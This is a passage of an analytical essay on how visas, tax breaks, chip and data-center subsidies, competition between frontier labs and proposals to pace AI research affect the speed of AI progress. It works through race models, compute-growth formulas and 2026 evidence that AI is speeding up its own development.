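The world gains or loses about a fifth of one researcher's work. If 100 people left the large cluster for the small one, total output would fall by about 0.14 percent. If Wiebe's results mean that cluster size has no effect, total output would not change.

An AI researcher's employer probably matters more to frontier research than the city they work in. A researcher who moves from a lab's San Francisco office to its London office keeps access to the same chips and unpublished results, but one who leaves the lab for a university, even in San Francisco, usually loses both. A government that persuades a frontier researcher to become a professor could therefore slow frontier research more than one that persuades a lab to open an office.

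A talented researcher in a country with few chips may contribute little to frontier AI. A visa that lets that person join a lab elsewhere can add a lot to frontier research, even though the total number of researchers stays the same. The gain is smaller if the lab already has too little computing power for its current researchers.

### How far taxes move top inventors

The most productive inventors matter disproportionately. Using American patent data for eight rich countries, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found that the average inventor in the top 1 percent has hundreds of times as many citations as the median inventor, and that better inventors move between countries more often.

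*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016) uses patent records since 1977 to estimate how top inventors respond to income tax. When the share of extra income that an inventor keeps after tax rises by 1 percent, the number of top inventors working in their home country rises by only about 0.03 percent, but the number of foreign top inventors rises by about 1 percent.

If a country with 1,000 top inventors of its own and 200 from abroad cuts its top tax rate from 50 to 45 percent, they keep 55 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, or 10 percent more. The country then keeps or brings home 3 of its own inventors and attracts 20 foreigners, but it also cuts taxes for 1,000 people who would have stayed anyway. A tax break for newcomers and returning citizens costs much less, and some European countries offer one. Either way, the 23 inventors would otherwise work in other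 countries, so the world total does not rise.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinational companies respond more to tax differences, but that inventors respond less to a country's tax rate if their company does much of its research there. It should therefore be hard to draw researchers away from labs that concentrate their research in California. Each foreign office that a lab opens makes its staff easier to attract abroad, because they can move without changing jobs.

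### What governments offered in 2025 and 2026

The United States made it more expensive to hire foreign researchers in September 2025, when President Trump raised the fee for a new H-1B, the country's main visa for skilled workers, to $100,000. He said this would protect Americans from losing jobs to lower-paid foreigners (BNN Bloomberg, *What to know about Trump's US$100,000 H-1B visa fee*). H-1B visas are also limited to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

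Twenty states sued over the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, and a federal judge struck it down in June 2026, CBS News reported. In July an appeals court refused to reinstate it because the administration had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). Trump extended the order imposing the fee while the case continued (Pavithran 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking and took comments until September 24 (Bureaucracy Times 2026, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*).

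A $100,000 fee would barely affect a frontier lab's most important hires. It is about 3 percent of three years' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year, 22 percent for a startup engineer who earns $150,000, and about half for a university researcher who earns $65,000. The fee would therefore mostly keep out people early in their careers, whom the labs might have hired later. Some of them would find work in allied countries instead, including at the labs' own offices there.

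While the United States was raising its visa fees, several allies announced funding or easier visas for researchers. Most of these programs cover every field of science, not only AI.

| Place | Program | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Choose Europe for Science, May 2025 | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Global Talent Fund, June 2025 | £54 million over five years, for 60 to 80 researchers |
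| Japan | Package to attract foreign researchers, June 2025 | ¥100 billion |
| Canada | Recruitment program, December 2025 | Up to C$1.7 billion, for more than 1,000 researchers |
| South Korea | K-Tech Pass, 2025 | Easier visas and lower income tax for engineers in advanced industries |

These are budgets and targets, so they are weak evidence of how many people moved. The people who did move may have been planning to leave already, since cuts to American research funding in 2025 gave scientists a reason to look abroad. In that case, a grant may have affected only whether they chose Toronto or Paris.

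### What labs pay

The British fund works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per researcher over five years, or at most £180,000 a year, and that money has to cover research costs as well as relocation. Canada's program comes to at most about C$1.7 million per researcher.

Frontier labs compete for their most valued staff with far larger sums. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. Altman had a reason to make a competitor look desperate, but the New York Times later reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. Both figures exceed Britain's entire fund of about $70 million.

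Public grants also buy very little computing power. At the Carnegie paper's price of $10 an hour for a GB200, £180,000 a year would pay for fewer than three chips running around the clock. A researcher used to running experiments on thousands of chips would have to change research topics, or find a company or public supercomputer to supply the rest of the computing power.

Income tax breaks are more likely to influence highly paid researchers, because the value of a tax break rises with pay. For someone earning $10 million a year, a tax rate 20 percentage points lower is worth $2 million a year, more than the British fund would spend on that person in five years. But a tax break only helps if an employer in the country is willing to pay that much, which in practice means a large technology company or a well-funded lab.

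Visas can matter for everyone, because a lab can't overcome a government's refusal by offering a higher salary. But the few people who shape the frontier can usually qualify under rules for exceptional talent, so loosening visa limits mostly affects the many engineers and young researchers who work with them. Public offers as a whole probably have little effect on where the leading researchers work and more effect on where the next group trains.

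### Spreading researchers out

Prato built a model of the EU and the United States to estimate how migration affects growth in both. In the model, a European tax break large enough to end the net loss of inventors to America increases European innovation and reduces American innovation. Europe's productivity growth rate is 3 percent higher for the first 25 years, then 3 percent lower in the long run, a loss of only about 0.04 percentage points a year. About half of that loss comes from losing the knowledge that inventors in America would have passed back to Europe.

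In the model, doubling the number of H-1B visas raises long-run growth by 4 percent in both the United States and Europe because more inventors work where they are most productive, although Europe innovates less itself and is less productive for a while. The model would therefore predict that keeping researchers out of the United States slows progress in both.

For AI, the model suggests that a subsidy spreading researchers across allied countries slows the frontier slightly and immediately, because the leading country loses people from the start. This prediction depends on the United States staying ahead. In the model, a European tax break big enough to reverse the flow of researchers and make Europe the leader raises long-run growth. The prediction also depends on migrants' knowledge reaching others, but frontier labs keep more of their methods secret than companies that file patents do.

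Spreading researchers out may increase their number worldwide. Someone who leaves a lab for a university can train students who would not otherwise have entered the field, and a country with a few well-known researchers may persuade students to choose AI over physics or finance. Prato found that researchers abroad also keep in touch with colleagues at home, and *Global Mobile Inventors* reports that countries often gain knowledge from the inventors they lose.

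But training takes years. If a researcher leaves a lab in 2026 and takes on three doctoral students a year, the first three will probably finish around 2031. By then nine or twelve more will be partway through, and the lab will have gone without the researcher for five years. The students may eventually contribute more than the researcher would have, unless AI systems have taken over much of the work they trained for. These systems already do a growing share of research at the labs.

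## Rivalry between labs and agreements between host countries

A subsidy can speed up AI even if it adds no chips. Labs divide their compute between customers and research, and a lab that fears losing to a rival has a reason to spend more of it on research. If public money keeps another lab competing, all the labs might shift compute toward research. Governments could slow AI down by agreeing to limit the pace of research, though countries that have paid for data centers may not want to.

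### Why competing labs go faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled the period of AI development from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab has its own compute, which doubles every six months. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and doing research to make its AI more capable. Four times the compute only doubles research speed.

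A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. But faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's value. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but considers only part of the risk it adds, because the rest falls on its rivals.

Gan adds up the monthly risk over the whole period and calls the total the cumulative hazard. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay cuts this total by at least a certain amount, the lab's "hurdle". For N competing labs:

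hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. If the labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint value, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, since one of them would win the prize however fast they moved.

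In the main scenario, three racing labs put half their compute into research and finish in 18 months. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, and then chose κ so that the labs would spend half their compute on research. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, and the model is more useful for estimating how changes in competition affect the pace. The 69 months requires labs to cut research to 0.06 percent of their compute, which is hard to imagine. If the delay were limited to a year, the best common rule would allow labs to spend 7.7 percent of their compute on research, and they would finish in 30 months with a 47 percent risk of catastrophe.

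*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes that teams can get ahead by skimping on safety and that the risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding a team can make the others less careful. The model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive. Gan's model instead fixes safety effort and lets labs choose their speed, and a catastrophe can start at any lab, including one that is losing.

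Labs can respond to competition in both ways, and Gan's results suggest that requiring safety effort would not slow the race. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the racing labs put the rest into research and leave none for customers. The risk falls only from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

### What another lab does to the race

The table shows how the hurdle changes with the number of labs. In Gan's main version, the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. In an alternative version, each new lab adds danger. The hurdles for five labs and for the alternative version come from Gan's formulas and parameters.

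| Labs | Hurdle, total danger fixed | Research share | Months to finish | Hurdle, each lab adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 | 7.5% |

In the main version of the model, a subsidy that kept a third lab in the race would bring the finish forward by almost ten months, and a fourth lab would bring it forward by another three and a half. Labs move faster with each added competitor because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival whose prize it can take.

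The alternative version seems closer to what a subsidy would do, because a new lab that trains its own frontier models adds another place where something can go wrong. In that version, the hurdle is highest with three labs. As more labs compete, each has a smaller chance of winning, so a head start adds less to its expected earnings. Research shares can then fall as labs join, and a subsidy for a fourth lab would slow the others slightly. Total risk still rises with each added lab in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

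Gan also assumes that each new lab brings its own compute, which overstates the total supply when chips are scarce. If a fourth lab instead took a quarter of the chips that three equal labs already had, and all four kept using 50 percent of their compute for research, they would finish in 19.7 months instead of 18, by Gan's formula for arrival dates. They would have to raise the research share to 67 percent to get back to 18 months. They might do that, since Gan cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who assumed a fixed pool of resources and found that when it is split among more labs, they put more of it toward speed.

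The large effects in the table also depend on the model leaving out customer revenue. The labs in Gan's model maximize only the discounted value they hold at the end, so four of them can put 95 percent of their compute into research and serve no customers. Real labs need revenue from customers, and money from investors who watch that revenue, to pay for their chips. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much an extra rival could raise the share of compute that goes to research.

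It is doubtful that subsidies add a serious rival, since public money has mostly funded developers that follow the frontier. But a follower can still matter in Gan's contest model, where a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5. A lab one year behind three tied leaders would win the prize about 12 percent of the time, and a lab two years behind them would win about 5 percent of the time.

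How governments pay may matter as much as how many labs they support. When labs receive income whether they win or lose, the prize is a smaller share of what is at stake. In Gan's model, cutting that share from 50 to 25 percent lowers research to about 8 percent of compute and lengthens the period to about 29 months. Raising it to 75 percent pushes research to its maximum. Guaranteed public contracts for several labs would therefore slow the race, while one large contract for the winner would speed it up.

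Public money for open models is less likely to change the race. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. Subsidizing one lab that publishes its work doesn't have this effect while the leading labs keep theirs secret.

### Proposals to slow down

Competition also puts a lab that slows down alone at a disadvantage. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The resulting reduction in risk is 27 percent of what it would be if all three complied. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it covers safety controls and audits and sets no limit on speed.

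That month Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, Anthropic would first let outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The companies would need government help because some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.

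Countries that host data centers would have a part in this even if they had no frontier lab. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on remote access to data centers outside the country. Remote access lets a company use chips abroad that it can't import. Governments in Europe, Asia or the Gulf would probably have to help check who rents the machines on their territory, and some data centers would lose customers as a result.

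China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. President Trump had also indicated he was not interested, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Leicht and Singer add that labs have not agreed on what "paced" research means, and that the science of verifying compliance is at an early stage.

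In November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, Amodei said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last. Amodei preferred a mix of national rules, chip controls and safeguards, which might gain one or two years.

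OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They argued that shared rules are needed to protect cautious labs, and said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. This could make governments reluctant to accept limits, especially those that have spent money to catch up.

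A limit that only democracies accept might also be too narrow. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification and proposes that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk help set testing standards. A wider process would have more authority over hosts outside the American alliances, but it would probably take longer to reach agreement, and Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two.

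### Would a host country gain from refusing a limit?

A government that has subsidized a data center can't recover the money by rejecting a limit on AI research, so its decision should depend on how much the data center will bring the country in future. The economic loss depends on the kind of limit, but ministers may still resist because they promised voters a return.

If research were limited, labs would use more of their chips to serve customers, as Gan points out, so the host country would keep most of the jobs and electricity sales. The chips' owner would earn less because more computing time would be for sale. Suppose frontier labs use half of the world's AI compute, and a common rule cuts research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the labs' compute. About 28 percent more compute would then be available for everything else. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the illustrative value from the earlier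 subsidy example, the price of compute would fall by about 15 percent.

The data center's owner would bear most of that loss. The host would lose some tax on profits, though India, with its 20-year tax holiday, would lose little. Europe would lose if it had promised to buy computing time at a fixed price, since it could have bought it for less. A ban on new data centers, by contrast, would deprive host countries of the construction work and power sales they were bidding for.

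If a limit applied only in other countries, a country that refused it could attract labs that wanted to escape it by moving their research. In Gan's model, a one-year head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent, so a lab would pay a lot to move. The country would bear only a small part of the added danger. If a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and refusal raised its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss worldwide would be $100 billion. A country that bore 1 percent of that loss would benefit from refusing if its gain from the new business exceeded $1 billion.

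Few allied hosts can make that offer. Most frontier labs are American, so a limit in American law could apply to them abroad, and the UAE needs American permission to import advanced chips. Countries with independent labs and their own chip supply, above all China, are freer to refuse.

Some allies might benefit from a limit. A capability threshold, as Altman and Brockman propose, would stop the leading labs before it affected those further behind. South Korea, for example, wants its national models to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's best, and a pause at the frontier would make that easier. A cap on every lab's research share would also slow the followers, so the governments that fund them would have less reason to support it.

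### Agreements that limit what governments pay

The EU has the strictest limits on subsidies among allied governments. EU law prohibits subsidies unless the European Commission approves them under an exception, such as regional development or research and innovation. Factories that receive money under the EU Chips Act must also be the first of their kind in Europe, according to CSIS's *A World of Chips Acts* (2024). The US federal government has no comparable power over its states, so New York could offer Micron $5.5 billion without federal approval.

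The first-of-its-kind rule stops EU members from bidding for ordinary factories. A factory can meet the rule even if the company would otherwise have built it in Asia, so an approved subsidy may add nothing to world capacity. Companies also need one or more national governments to commit money before they can seek the Commission's approval, and this step may delay construction. The EU tried to limit other delays by letting governments speed up permits for these factories, including by relaxing some environmental requirements.

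The United States and the EU have also agreed to share information about chip subsidies, to avoid a "race to the bottom". They did so through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum they created in 2021. Sharing information can protect a government from a company that exaggerates a rival's offer. In the earlier example of two countries bidding for a data center, country A won with a subsidy of $0.4 billion but would have paid up to $0.5 billion, so a company could have gained another $0.1 billion by bluffing. Shared information would prevent that, but A would still have to match B's real offer.

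World trade rules apply more widely but do not restrict most of this competition. The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods, and lets members challenge other subsidies that harm their industries. Allies that all subsidize chip factories have little reason to bring such cases against one another. The agreement covers only goods, so it offers little protection against subsidies for data centers, which sell a service.

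Both the American and EU chip programs accept applications from the other side's companies, which limits favoritism but gives companies more governments to play off against each other. The American program originally required companies that received $150 million or more to return part of any profits above an agreed level, a rule allies could copy to reduce windfalls. If all allied governments adopted such a rule, companies could not avoid it by moving to another ally, and it would have little effect on which factories they build.

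A complete ban on cash subsidies among allies would save their taxpayers a lot of money but would probably change AI timelines very little. It would remove the small amount of compute that general subsidies add, about 0.3 percent in the earlier example with scarce chips. But it would also stop governments from paying companies to accept slow sites, and without payment few companies would accept Germany's long wait for power if they could build somewhere faster. Governments that still wanted data centers would have to compete on permits and grid connections instead.

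### Agreements that speed building

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on energy subsidies, tax cuts or other support for an industry that is already profitable. They recommend faster reviews for data centers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or agree to pay certain taxes. They also propose that democracies fast-track approval of each other's infrastructure investments and develop a common industrial policy for critical minerals and other supplies that they now depend on outsiders for.

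The proposals are meant to put a larger share of the buildout in democracies, not to speed up the buildout as a whole. They could still speed it up when power, not chips, is in short supply. Otherwise, fast tracks would mostly move data centers between countries, as intended. Joint support for scarce minerals could raise chip or transformer output in the longer run, but only if a mineral shortage is limiting it.

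The United States started Pax Silica in December 2025 to work with its partners to secure supply chains for chips and AI, from minerals and energy to factories and data centers. It is closer to the Carnegie proposal than to an agreement to limit subsidies, because securing a supply chain doesn't require members to spend less on factories and could give them a reason to spend more.

Research agreements can save money and speed up progress. CSIS reports that imec, a Belgian chip research center, suggested working on technologies 7 to 10 years from use while its American counterpart worked on those 4 to 6 years away. This split would reduce the duplication that occurs when each government funds its own program. However, the Commerce Department has since cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the American chip research budget, so there is less American research to coordinate.

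Faster building may be compatible with slower AI research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to share safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for national and international standards that fit together. A government could offer a quick permit if the operator lets inspectors check how labs use the chips. A country that required this alone might lose the project to a neighbor, but the condition would be harder to avoid if a group of allies shared it. They would have to agree on it before the data centers opened, because a permit gives a government much less influence over a company once its data center is running.

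## From extra compute to earlier dates

A subsidy that adds 1 percent to the world's AI compute makes a given level of AI capability arrive earlier by about the time the industry would have taken to add that 1 percent by itself. At recent growth rates, that is two or three days. The gain is larger if subsidies raise the growth rate of compute, and smaller if AI progress depends heavily on something other than compute.

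### Turning a percentage into days

Suppose compute grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it equals K × e^(g × t). A subsidy then raises it once by a fraction x, and growth continues at the old rate. The new path is:

(1 + x) × K × e^(g × t) = K × e^(g × (t + ln(1 + x)/g))

At every date, the world with the subsidy has as much compute as the world without it would have ln(1 + x)/g years later. If capability follows compute, every milestone comes earlier by that amount:

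time gained = ln(1 + x) / g

If compute doubles every six months, g is about 1.39 a year. Ten percent more compute equals 0.095/1.39 = 0.069 years of growth, or 25 days. The table also covers the earlier example, in which a general 5 percent subsidy added 0.9 percent more compute with scarce supply and 4.3 percent with flexible supply.

| How fast compute grows | Days gained from 0.9% more | Days gained from 4.3% more | Days gained from 10% more |
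|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year (doubles every six months) | 2 | 11 | 25 |
| Threefold a year | 3 | 14 | 32 |
| Twofold a year | 5 | 22 | 50 |
| 1.25-fold a year | 15 | 69 | 156 |

Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A dollar buys more compute each year, so the labs' compute probably grows somewhat faster than their spending.

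Compute growth may slow in later years. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030 and 1.25-fold a year by 2058. At the slowest of these rates, a given percentage of extra compute is worth about six times as many days as it is today.

### Why capability might follow compute

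The formula assumes that capability follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a reason to think so in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from two trends up to 2025, that time horizons doubled about every seven months and that OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at a steady exponential rate. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the training methods, which improves through experiments. Because ideas get harder to find, methods keep improving at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing.

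With their estimates for the two effects, this becomes:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute

The 0.454 means that 1 percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent if methods stay the same. The 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, means that 1 percent more experiment compute eventually makes methods 0.95 percent better. When compute doubles every six months, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured.

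About half of the gain from extra compute therefore comes from larger training runs, and the other half arrives over the following months as experiments produce results. A milestone soon after the new chips start running would move by only about half as much as the formula implies. Whitfill and colleagues also ignore the months a lab needs to train a model.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 offer a test of the link between training compute and time horizon, because the models within each family differ mainly in size and training compute. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with the same slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation, and 95 percent after a correction for how much data the larger models had. But these are only two families, and the trend flattens at the high end. If returns to compute do decline, each extra percent of compute adds less capability.

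### Whose compute it is

The formula applies to the labs that set the frontier, not to the whole world. Their compute can rise by more or less than the world's:

rise at the labs = rise worldwide × (labs' share of the new compute / labs' share of existing compute)

Suppose the frontier labs use half of the world's AI compute, more than Epoch AI estimated, and subsidies raise the world total by 4.3 percent. If the labs get half of the new chips, their compute also rises by 4.3 percent, which makes frontier advances arrive 11 days earlier. If they get a quarter of the chips, the gain is 6 days, and if they get all of them, it is 22 days. If every new chip goes to public services, universities and local companies, the dates do not change.

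Much of what allied governments support is meant partly for domestic users, which puts it at the low end of this range. Data centers that large cloud companies build and rent to frontier labs are at the high end, but they are also the most likely to be built without government support.

The gain also depends on how labs divide their compute between research and customers. If half of a lab's compute goes to research and the lab puts all of a 10 percent increase into research, its research compute rises by 20 percent, for a gain of 48 days instead of 25. If the lab uses the increase only for customers, the gain is close to zero, apart from the effect of the added revenue. Competition between labs could raise the research share. Outsiders mostly can't see this split, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish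 how they allocate compute.

### When the growth rate changes

Delays are much larger when compute stops growing. An AI Futures Project model forecasts when AI will automate all of a lab's coding. In one run, this happens in 2030 if compute grows as expected. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it happens in 2039. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it happens in March 2031, a delay of about a year.

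The two delays differ because a halt in growth leaves the existing chips running. At first, labs can run nearly as many experiments as they would have without the halt. The gap then widens every year, so a halt shortly before a milestone delays it much less than one several years before. The dates also depend on a forecast that has since changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. If Kokotajlo's new median is right, a halt in 2029 would come too late to delay that milestone, though it could still delay later ones.

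A slowdown in compute growth has a similar effect. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute stays on trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their model, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the required growth falls in the slow period.

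A subsidy that offsets part of such a slowdown can bring a milestone forward by months. Suppose a milestone needs 64 times today's compute, or six doublings. At one doubling every six months, that takes three years. If a shortage of electricity cuts growth to one doubling a year after the first year, the first two doublings still take a year but the other four take four years, so the milestone comes two years late. If faster grid connections then raise growth from 1 to 1.1 doublings a year, the last four doublings take 3.6 years and the milestone comes about four months earlier. A one-time 10 percent increase in compute at the start of the slow period would bring it forward by only 50 days.

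Buying that faster growth with cash would be expensive for governments. Compute would have to be 7 percent higher than otherwise after one year, 15 percent higher after two and 23 percent higher after three. In a market of almost $1 trillion a year, the first year's increase means at least $70 billion of extra purchases. By the earlier estimates, each extra dollar of compute takes between $1.20 and $5.70 of public money, so that year alone would cost at least $86 billion with flexible supply and about $410 billion with scarce supply. Faster permits would cost far less where power is the limit.

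Most of the subsidized chip capacity that matters for AI starts production in 2028 or later, so it can't prevent a bottleneck in 2027. It could ease one in 2030 if the milestones people care about haven't been reached by then.

The same method gives a rough value for moving chip factories out of Taiwan, where a war or blockade could cut off new chips and halt the growth of compute while existing chips kept running. If there is a 2 percent chance of a halt that delays AI by nine years, as in the 2027 run, and subsidized factories elsewhere would shorten that delay by a tenth, the expected gain is 2 percent of 0.9 years, or about a week. The 2 percent and the tenth are guesses, but the result shows that preparing for an unlikely disaster can save as many expected days as the ordinary supply of extra chips.

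### If compute matters less

Some researchers think progress depends less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues believe. Gan (2026) reuses the model of competing labs in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and assumes rather than estimates its elasticity of 0.5 between research compute and the pace of progress. In the AI Futures Model, ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, an elasticity of 0.4.

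A lower elasticity reduces the progress that a subsidy's extra compute produces, but it also slows the progress from ordinary compute growth, so each unit of progress saves more days. The two effects at least partly offset each other. If compute is the only driver of progress, they cancel in the long run, and the time gained is again ln(1 + x)/g.

The effect is somewhat smaller over a short period. In Gan's main scenario, which lasts 18 months, labs with 10 percent more compute from the first day would do research about 4.9 percent faster and finish 16 days earlier. With 4.3 percent more compute they would finish 7 days earlier, and with 0.9 percent more, between one and two days earlier.

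The time saved shrinks more when progress also comes from sources that do not depend on compute growth, such as human researchers, because they speed up the frontier without making the extra chips more useful. When Whitfill and colleagues added the growth of OpenAI's staff to their model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. With the same inputs, 10 percent more compute brings dates forward by about 22 days instead of 25.

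Better methods are the other candidate. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount of training compute and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

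This weakens the case that subsidies speed up AI by making training runs bigger, but not the case that they do so by allowing more experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab that trains its models cheaply can still be short of chips for experiments.

Kwa's model illustrates how both can hold. Kwa assumes that software becomes five times as efficient each year while compute grows 2.6-fold, so the two together grow 13-fold. At that rate, 10 percent more compute brings progress forward by 14 days through larger training runs alone, and by more once the extra experiments improve software. Kwa gives labor only 12 to 35 percent of the weight in research output and the rest to compute. Changing labor's weight within that range barely moves the forecast, since both inputs grow quickly. In the median run, AI automates more than 99 percent of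 AI research in late 2032.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A larger problem with the main model is that Whitfill and colleagues assume compute, not labor, limits the search for better methods. This rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI improves itself faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. They state that their forecasts hold only until such a takeoff begins.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI already speeds up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up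 to AI. Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80 percent figure. The result was higher than some experts had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

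Time-horizon measurements support the same conclusion. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues started from. The two figures are not strictly comparable because METR now uses harder tasks. If time horizons grew in strict proportion to compute, compute would now have to double equally fast, and Anthropic's spending suggests that it does not.

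Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labor AI must be supplying. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if training compute grows no faster, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally in finding methods, labor must rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra thinks the current increase in labor may be about 10 times, because each new method is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

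Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. If software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, quadrupling labor alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and research compute makes it 4 times as fast. After allowing for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute labs use for experiments, so they could both be right.

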